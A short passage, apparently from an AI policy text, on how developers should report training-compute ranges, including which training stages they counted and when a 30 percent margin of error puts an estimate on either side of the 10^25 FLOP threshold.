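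For ranges to be useful, the developer should say which stages it counted, because leaving out reinforcement learning or synthetic data could move a model into a lower range. It should also say when its margin of error crosses a limit between ranges. With a 30 percent margin, if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25. A regulator could reserve its detailed requests for those cases.
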